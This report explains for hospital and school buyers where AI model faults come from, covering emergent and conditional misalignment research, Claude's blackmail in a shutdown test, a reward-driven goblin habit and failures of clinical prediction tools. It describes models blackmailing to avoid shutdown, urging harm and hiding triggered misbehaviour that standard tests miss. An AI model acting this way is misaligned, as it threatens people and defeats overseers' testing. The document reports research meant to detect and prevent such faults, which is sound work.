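OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may affect the model by making misbehaviour a more prominent topic, whatever the AI in the documents does. This would also help explain the awkward result in the smaller models. But OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so the models it tested also differ from those a hospital would buy.

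In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues measured how easily later training overrides a tendency learned from documents. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages, and trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents about it. Some documents described dispatchers that follow a charter of fair rules, and others described ones that choose the cheapest crew. They then trained each model on 8,192 worked examples in which both approaches gave the same answer.

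When the two approaches later conflicted, the model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time. The team then repeated the training, but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter. After this training, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, but in conversation it described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before.

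This result comes from one artificial setting, and the team ran most versions only once. Even so, it is a reason to be wary of buying a model because of its stated principles. For example, asking an assistant about a school's safeguarding rules won't show whether it will follow them.

### Post-training data can also be the source

Post-training can introduce harmful tendencies as well as remove them. Suppliers often adapt a general model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a fairly small set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example could make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect now known by the paper's title.

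A later journal version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), presents the evidence more fully. The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and gave no warning of it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

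The model also changed in ways unrelated to code. When asked what to do about boredom, it suggested looking through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs that might make the user woozy. In other answers it proposed hiring a hitman or said that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. Another language model judged the answers.

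Control experiments narrowed down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have the effect, and neither did fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests. On these tests, the same insecure code also did not cause it when the user in the examples requested the code for a security lesson. Betley and colleagues concluded that the effect depends on the intent that the examples imply. A helpful assistant could write flawed code when asked, but doing so secretly suggests that the assistant is malicious or careless.

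The effect also occurs with training data unrelated to programming. The journal paper reviews other teams' experiments in which models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice on extreme sports gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Another group found the effect in models trained on flawed examples about health, education and other subjects.

Researchers disagree about how common it is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, although earlier work had reported it in models with as few as 500 million parameters. Differences in measurement may explain part of the disagreement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes evidence that changing the judge or threshold used to score the same answers substantially changes the measured rate. It also describes evidence that the usual test does not separate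 misalignment from a general loss of ability, which may also cause a model to give dangerous advice.

### How pre-training and post-training combine

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) summarises a theory that links the two sources. Under this theory, a model learns many characters, or personas, from pre-training text, and post-training then brings out and refines one of them as the assistant. Fine-tuning on secretly flawed answers would then shift the model towards a malicious character it has already learned.

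*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers some of the best evidence that fine-tuning can draw on harmful tendencies already in a model. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity, shared across four unrelated subjects, in a model they had not yet fine-tuned. When they blocked the pattern throughout fine-tuning, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added it to the original model without fine-tuning, up to 45.4% of answers became misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning to predict how it would score afterward, even when they took that activity from a model with no post-training.

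If this is right, a tendency may come from both pre-training and post-training. The model would have learned the character in pre-training, and the flawed examples would then have selected it. The supplier would still be in the better position to prevent the problem, because it chose the examples and can change them far more easily than anyone can repeat pre-training.

The same mechanism may also produce helpful tendencies. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report that rewarding good conduct in realistic scenarios improved models' behaviour on subjects outside their training, and that the gains persisted when people tried to provoke bad behaviour.

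### What this means for a supplier to hospitals or schools

A supplier might fine-tune a model on a hospital's past advice to patients or on teachers' written feedback. Most of these examples would be sound, whereas the experiments above mostly used data in which every answer was flawed. In one study that Betley and colleagues review, broad misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), only one of six models became significantly misaligned after training on flawed advice mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat. A few bad examples in a large archive are therefore unlikely to make an assistant openly malicious.

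Harmful examples mixed into ordinary training data could still cause misalignment that general tests miss. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they added an instruction to format the answer as code, the figure was 22.3%. The same instruction still produced some misalignment when only 5% of the examples were insecure.

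Retraining did not reliably solve the problem either. Dubiński and colleagues took models fine-tuned only on insecure code and trained them on up to 10,000 good conversations. The models could then pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the original coding tasks. The researchers also found that GPT-4.1 models trained on the examples with an educational purpose, which had seemed safe, misbehaved when a prompt mentioned that purpose.

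The equivalent of the code format would be a letter template for a hospital supplier, and might be the marking form for a school supplier. The template would appear in nearly every real use but in hardly any general safety test, so a supplier could find no problem in testing while its customers encountered the fault every day. The obvious precaution is to run safety questions both with and without the product's real templates. No experiment here tested a real hospital or school product, so the size of this risk is unknown.

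Checking the examples is also harder than looking for wrong facts, because a reviewer who checked only drug names and doses could miss much of the problem. *TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) studied which words in 6,849 pieces of medical advice contributed most to the change in a model. In a Llama model, words that expressed unwarranted certainty were over-represented among the most influential words, and medical terms were under-represented. When the researchers made the training software ignore the most influential words, misalignment fell 23-fold, while ignoring the same number of random words made no difference.

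Suppliers can also save copies of the model during fine-tuning and test each one. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the performance on the task. Betley and colleagues were less hopeful because the model in their experiments kept improving at the task as misalignment grew. Early stopping is easy enough to try, but the supplier would still need to test the copy it chose.

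### Two laboratories trace a behaviour to its source

Developers can investigate their own models more closely than outsiders can, because they have the training data and the earlier versions. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of where an unwanted behaviour came from.

In a fictional test, Anthropic's Claude 4 models had access to a company's emails, from which they learned that they faced shutdown and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They sometimes tried to blackmail him by threatening to expose the affair. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations: the safety training had rewarded such behaviour by mistake, some other part of post-training had encouraged it, or the safety training had left a gap and the models had fallen back on expectations from pre-training.

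They favour the third. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat without tools for taking actions, while the test let the model send emails. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a different name, which suggests that safety training had tied good behaviour partly to the character called Claude.

The team then trained experimental models on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about AI characters who behave well. With the largest set, the blackmail rate dropped from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In further experiments, the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. Behaviour also improved during reinforcement learning in a model that had not trained on the documents, which the team takes as evidence against the first two explanations.

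That last step is weaker than the rest. The team used only reinforcement learning tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether training for other skills, such as coding, had encouraged the blackmail. The success of the good stories also doesn't prove that bad stories caused the blackmail, since good examples might help whatever the cause. A more direct test would remove the stories about hostile AI and repeat pre-training, as Tice and colleagues did with much smaller models.

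Anthropic's public explanation was firmer. The Next Web (2026) quotes the company's researchers as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The technical account gives at least as much weight to the gap in safety training. That gap matters to a hospital because an assistant that behaves well in conversation may not have had equivalent training for ordering tests or sending messages.

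OpenAI's case was trivial by comparison, but the evidence for it is better. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why the company's models had begun to use goblins and gremlins so often in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. The optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

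OpenAI then examined the rewards it had used in post-training by comparing answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with these words. OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy personality was switched on, but the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate when the personality was off. Some of the models' own answers had also gone into later training data, which probably reinforced the habit.

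The effects of a reward that slightly favoured confident wording could spread in the same way, and a clinician would find them much harder to notice in a discharge letter than a mention of goblins. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool for the new model to avoid mentioning the creatures.

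## Why can a model pass its tests and then fail at a new hospital or school?

Developers usually test a prediction model on cases they held back from its training data. A good score means the model will probably do well on more people from the same source, recorded in the same way. The score is much weaker evidence of how the model will do at a hospital with different patients, scanners or record-keeping. If the training data recorded the wrong outcome, the held-back cases did too, so the test can't expose the fault even at the original site.

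### When the test uses the wrong outcome too

Many US health systems use software to help choose patients with complex needs for extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used commercial tool. Unusually for outsiders, they had access to its inputs, its scores and records of what later happened to the patients.

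The tool used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Cost was a proxy label for the need for care. The inputs did not include race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme, and prompted doctors to consider it for those above the 55th percentile.

The team compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so the tool passed its makers' test. But among patients at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia.

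The health system spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the lower spending, including practical barriers to getting care, discrimination and distrust of doctors.

The team simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real model would match this, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model would have to predict. To get a better idea of what a developer could achieve, the team also trained new models that differed only in their label. Black patients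 made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues on a version that used the same data and training process but predicted a combination of health and cost. With this version, the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score was 84% smaller. Testing the original tool at more hospitals would not have exposed the bias if each hospital had compared the tool's predictions only with costs.

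A school could make the same mistake by training a tool on past referrals for extra help. If teachers had overlooked some pupils' difficulties, both the training data and the test data would list those pupils as not needing help.

### Shortcuts: recognising the hospital as well as the disease

A model can also learn to predict the right outcome from the wrong evidence. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained models to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. They used 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

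The AUC, or area under the curve, measures a model's performance as the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A model trained on images from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The higher figure was misleading even for the hospitals that supplied the training data. The same model scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. The combined score was higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. In roughly three-quarters of the pairs of a sick and a healthy patient, the sick one came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. A model that recognises the hospital can rank these pairs correctly without examining the lungs.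 Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

Another model correctly identified the source hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

Zech and colleagues then varied the pneumonia rates at the two sources, Mount Sinai and NIH, while keeping the overall rate at 5%. When both had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on images from those two sources and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on images from those sources and fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana. The shortcut therefore improved the test score while making the model worse elsewhere.

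Performance doesn't always drop much at a new site. It fell significantly in only three of the five comparisons between hospitals in the original data, and models trained on a single source did about as well in Indiana as they did on that source. But Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so a moderate drop there would have been hard to detect.

The same problem can arise within one hospital. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and a model could tell their images apart every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so the type of scanner was a clue to the diagnosis. A model that relied on this clue could become less accurate when the hospital replaced its equipment.

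Some shortcuts work in tests at almost every hospital but leave a model of little use in practice. For example, many X-rays of a collapsed lung show the chest drain that doctors inserted to treat it. A model that learns to detect the drain could score well at any hospital but miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

### Underspecification: equal scores, different behaviour

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that models trained in the same way on the same data often fail in different ways, so shortcuts in the data are not the whole problem. Underspecification means that many different models do equally well on the training data and the test, so arbitrary details of training determine which one the developer gets.

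A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose two measurements, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are always equal in the training data, and the correct answer is their shared value. The model

*f* = *w x*₁ + (1 − *w*) *x*₂

is then perfect for any value of *w*. At a new hospital, a patient has *x*₁ = 10 and *x*₂ = 4. The model predicts 10 if *w* is 1, 4 if *w* is 0 and 7 if *w* is 0.5. Nothing in the original test could have shown which of these models the developer had.

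D'Amour and colleagues tested this on models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten models that differed only in the random numbers used to start part of the training. Their AUCs were similar on the standard test but varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. Two of the models gave similarly reliable probabilities for the familiar cameras, but the reliability of their probabilities differed markedly for the new one. The new-camera test had only 287 images, but the team's statistical check suggested that its small size did not explain the extra variation.

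They found the same effect in BERT, an early language model. They pre-trained it five times on the same text, then fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did this about equally well, but they differed greatly in how closely they linked jobs with gender. The correlation between a model's associations and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Identical data can therefore produce weaker or stronger stereotypes, which is another reason it is hard to trace a finished model's bias to its pre-training text. BERT is tiny by current standards and had none of a chatbot's post-training, so current models may vary much more or much less.

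When a hospital tests a model locally and gets a good result, that result applies only to the particular model it tested. If the supplier retrains the model, the new version may behave differently with the hospital's cameras, even if it was trained on the same data and gets the same overall score.

### Distribution shift and the Epic sepsis model

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. A well-known medical example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it.

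Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it identified only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time.

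Different patients may explain some of this gap, but the definition of sepsis probably explains a good deal of it. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a more clinical definition and excluded scores recorded after clinicians had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. The case is partly another example of a bad proxy label.

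Comparing hospitals under a single definition gives clearer evidence of shift. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared four US health systems this way in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, and the original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* supports the low result in Michigan, with a pooled AUC of 0.65 for the same model.

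Epic released a second version of that model in 2022, which each hospital can train further on its own records. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it was also trained using a standard clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, better than the original at every site. Epic told them that 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, but that more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one.

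The improvement seems real, though its exact size is uncertain. All four health systems had adapted the model to their own patients, so the study can't show how well it works without that adaptation. They were already using its alerts, which may have prompted some of the tests and antibiotics that counted towards a diagnosis of sepsis.

The model's performance still varied by site. It did worst at the two specialist referral centres, which had more complicated patients and higher rates of sepsis. It did better where more cases began in the emergency department, probably because sepsis that develops during a hospital stay is harder to predict.

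### Why alerts become less reliable when a condition is rare

A model can give disappointing results at a new site even if it is as accurate as before. Suppose it has a sensitivity of 80% (it flags 80% of people with a condition) and a specificity of 90% (of the people without the condition, there are 90% it does not flag). The table shows the results for 1,000 people when the condition is common and when it is rare.

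| | 20% have the condition | 2% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 160 | 16 |
| People without the condition | 800 | 980 |
| False alerts | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 160 ÷ 240 = 67% | 16 ÷ 114 = 14% |

In general, if *p* is the share of people with the condition, the share of alerts that are correct is

(sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

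This share is called the positive predictive value. The AUC doesn't reflect the change, because it compares one person who has the condition with one who doesn't, regardless of how rare the condition is.

The sepsis results show the same effect. Wong, Currey and colleagues set the alert threshold at each site to catch 60% of cases. The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth in Cleveland, with an AUC of 0.92, but only 1.8% of visits there involved sepsis, and 20% of alerts were correct. At Oregon Health & Science University, the AUC was lower, at 0.85, but sepsis was more than three times as common, and 26% of alerts were correct.

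The arithmetic also applies to flagging pupils. Suppose a supplier tests a tool in schools where 20% of pupils drop out, then sells it to a school of 1,000 pupils where 2% do. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the tool flags 114 pupils, of whom 98 would have stayed anyway, and misses four of the 20 who will leave. If a flag leads to a friendly talk with a tutor, the false alerts take up little more than staff time. If it keeps pupils off a demanding course, those 98 are excluded needlessly.

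### Connecting the model to local records

Even a suitable model depends on the data it receives. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) describes common faults in the software that supplies that data. The team that runs a database may rename or remove a column without notice, or change what a field means. The first visible symptom usually appears several steps from the cause.

A model can easily fail at a new site that records the same measurement in different units. Laboratories report creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in either milligrams per decilitre or micromoles per litre. A normal result of 1 in the first unit is about 88 in the second, so a model that expects the first would treat a healthy patient's result as a sign of severe kidney failure. Similarly, if one school counts absences in days and another in half-days, a pupil with the same attendance would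 appear to have twice as many absences at the second school.

Faults are safest when they stop the system. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that runs imaging models inside hospitals. At the Montreal Heart Institute, 92 of 607 attempts to run a heart model failed over about six weeks. In each failed attempt, the software had retrieved a study without the type of image the model needed, so it did not run the model and showed staff the reason. Without this check, a system might have produced a confident result from the wrong image.

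Kadoury and colleagues also inspected models waiting for clinical use. One had a description file that listed the wrong type of scan, and others lacked essential files, including one needed to sort heart ultrasound images by view. None of these had reached clinicians. But clinicians did see some errors from models already running, and 19 of their 140 negative ratings concerned the wrong set of images or the wrong side of the body.

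#### Thresholds and missing data

An alert threshold that suits one hospital can be wrong for another. The second version of Epic's sepsis model gives scores from 0 to 100. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta would have needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases, even though the software would have appeared to work normally.

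Local routines can also affect how often a model lacks the data it needs. Epic advises against relying on the model's scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, so the published AUCs leave them out. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory but 30.1% at Michigan. Hospitals differ in how quickly they can take and process blood, so the same product can leave more patients without a usable warning at one hospital than at another.

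#### Language models have the same problem

A language model can read free text, but it still depends on tidy records to find the right documents. *Configurable Clinical Information Extraction with Agentic RAG* (2026) describes a system that searches a hospital's records and extracts facts from them. The records often lacked a document's author, the dates of the hospital stay it belonged to, or its links to other documents. Clinicians managed because they knew how their hospital worked, but the system lacked that knowledge. The paper suggests that the gaps arose because hospitals had designed their records mainly for billing.

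*ClinLens* (2026) measured a similar weakness in language-model agents, which carry out a task over many steps. In 1,010 attempts at analysing patient data, the agents produced usable files and found the right patient 89.0% of the time, but they also found the right hospital episode in only 5.8% of attempts. Errors included linking a chest X-ray to more than one admission. About 5.4% of final answers were correct, but none came from an analysis that passed every check. The results show why testing a model on prepared case summaries, with the right documents already selected, can miss its main weakness. These were difficult research tasks, so the figures don't predict how often a hospital assistant would summarise the wrong admission.

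Sometimes the fault is in the prompt or the on-screen controls. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) reports that an assistant built into a health record system had attributed words to the wrong speaker, which its developers fixed within one release by rewriting the prompt. Their scoring of the assistant's output had missed other problems, and they had to redesign the on-screen controls to solve them.

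### Updates that the site doesn't control

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional safety engineering assumes an approved system stays the same until its owner changes it. That assumption fails when a product relies on another company's language model, which may change without notice.

Underspecification makes such changes harder to judge. A new version may match or beat the old one on the supplier's own tests, and the supplier may reasonably call it an improvement. It could still handle a hospital's abbreviations less well, or mark one type of essay more harshly. If the version changed halfway through a school year, pupils who had done equally good work could receive different marks depending on when they submitted it.

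A hospital or school may not know which version of a model it is using. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* notes that some vendors do not disclose the exact version. It recommends that researchers record the dates of use and any changes the vendor announces, and keep examples of the model's output. Because a hospital or school can't count on hearing about every update, it could also save a set of its own test cases and run them on a fixed schedule.

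Hospitals do not yet seem to check clinical AI routinely after installing it. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews of clinical AI. The reviews consistently recommended monitoring after installation, but they offered little evidence from mature monitoring systems in everyday care and no standard for how far performance should fall before a hospital acts.

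## What goes wrong when clinicians and patients rely on a capable model?

A model can suit a hospital's patients and records and still do little to improve anyone's health, because a clinician or patient has to turn its answers into decisions. Models now do very well on tests with simulated cases, but these tests often leave out that step.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, order tests and debate the answer. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it found the right diagnosis 83% of the time. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and internet search, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The physicians were generalists, who would normally refer the hardest cases to specialists, so the first comparison favors the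 system. This explains less of the gap on the emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft plans a hospital study.

MAI-DxO worked through its cases alone, and the result can be quite different when a physician makes the decisions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which physicians diagnosed written cases with or without access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance, even though the model alone scored 92%.

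### A randomised trial in Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence from ordinary care. It covers 16 clinics in and around Nairobi run by Penda Health, a private network. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, treat most patients there.

The clinics use a tool called AI Consult, which runs OpenAI's GPT-4o inside the electronic record. It checks what the officer types and shows a green signal for no concerns, yellow for minor ones and red for critical ones, with advice on what to change. The officer can follow the advice or ignore it.

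The team randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Researchers phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Family doctors who did not know which officers had the tool then decided whether treatment had failed. Failure included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and having a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

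Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After the team adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). That interval is compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase.

The raw percentages slightly favour working without the tool, while the adjusted figure favours using it. This is probably because the team randomised officers rather than patients, and the two groups of patients came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients with the tool and 24 without, while another contributed 90 with it and 585 without. If treatment fails more often at some clinics for reasons unrelated to AI, the raw comparison is misleading. The adjusted comparison is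 fairer, and its estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but it does not establish a benefit.

In absolute terms, the plausible range is 13 fewer to 1 more failures per 1,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. It could also miss a rare harm. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious events, including six deaths, to the tool, but a study would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in events this rare.

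The officers' records did improve. The expert panel reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes higher when officers had the tool. The odds of a higher rating were about 1.7 times as high on each measure. Spending on antibiotics also fell by about $0.15 per patient, while the model cost $0.04.

#### What the officers did with the alerts

The panel also examined 1,000 cases in which the tool had shown a red alert. The panel rated the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified.

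Most of the 716 unjustified decisions probably came from officers trusting the tool too little. Even if every decision about the 82 neutral or unsafe pieces of advice was unjustified, and so was every decision to follow advice fully, these would account for at most 277 of the 716. In at least 439 cases, the officer received sound advice and followed only some or none of it, without a good reason in the panel's view. Some officers may have had reasons that they did not record, such as a patient who could not afford a test.

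This helps explain how a tool with mostly good advice can make little difference to patients. Another possible explanation is that Penda already audited its officers' work regularly, which left less room for improvement. Officers at the same clinic could also pass on what they had learned from the tool. Since the trial, developers have released much stronger models than GPT-4o, which would give better advice, but officers would still have to act on it.

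#### Fewer errors in the notes

An earlier study of AI Consult, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), seems more favourable. It compared 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Independent physicians read the notes and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Nearly all the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

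The two studies' findings are more consistent than these results suggest. Both found better records, and neither showed that patients recovered better. In the earlier study, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians who judge care from notes may count a more thorough note as better care even if the treatment was the same. The lower antibiotic spending in the later trial suggests that the tool changed some decisions, but many common infections clear up whatever the clinician prescribes.

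Korom and colleagues also describe how the tool's usefulness depended on the way Penda built it into its clinics. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to ask for advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then made the checks automatic. It considered running them when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The final version checks each part of the record as soon as the clinician moves on from it.

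Penda adjusted the instructions that define a red alert, because clinicians would have learned to ignore alerts if there were too many. It also fixed a fault in which dismissing one alert triggered another check, which could produce a run of pop-ups. It preferred a fast model to a slower one that reasons at length, because advice is little use after the decision has been made. The tool's effect grew once Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use it, though none of these changes made the model better at medicine.

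### When the advice is wrong

Officers in Kenya often ignored good advice, but clinicians can also accept bad advice. Automation bias can lead them to act on a wrong suggestion, or to overlook a problem because the software did not flag it. Wrong suggestions are fairly rare in a good product, so researchers usually study automation bias by planting errors.

In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, they classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% for the least experienced radiologists and about 46% for the most experienced.

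Training in how AI works does not solve the problem either. In a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), physicians who had completed 20 hours of such training worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group received sound advice on all six, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%. Because no group worked without AI, the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

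It is hard to predict from such experiments how often automation bias will cause harm in practice. Their suggestions are wrong far more often than a good product's would be, which inflates the number of mistakes participants make. But frequent errors may also make participants more careful, so a clinician who has seen a hundred correct suggestions in a row might be more likely to accept the next wrong one.

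#### Benefit and bias in the same study

Clinicians can also make the same mistake as a model without having seen its answer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) accounted for this. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. In some, a diagnostic assistant listened and displayed suggestions, while in the others its suggestions were hidden from the doctor.

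Doctors included the right diagnosis among their three best guesses 74.6% of the time when they could see the assistant's suggestions, compared with 62.3% when they could not. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% if they could not, so most of the agreement would probably have happened anyway. The difference of 17 percentage points is a better estimate of automation bias than the 55.8%, but there were too few cases with a wrong main suggestion to rule out chance. The study was also small, and one of its authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

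A tool can therefore mislead its users in the cases it gets wrong and still help patients overall. The evidence for this is much stronger in breast screening. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut image-reading work by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI. Automation bias may have caused readers to miss some cancers, but they found more overall with the tool.

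#### A trial that found no sign of copying

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for automation bias in real consultations. At two hospitals in western China, a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist and wrote a report with a possible diagnosis and suggested tests. The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes after a chatbot interview and 4.41 minutes without one.

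If specialists were copying the reports, the notes they wrote with them might differ from the notes they wrote without them. The team trained software to tell the two apart, and it did little better than guessing, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of 0.57. The notes' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans also showed no significant differences.

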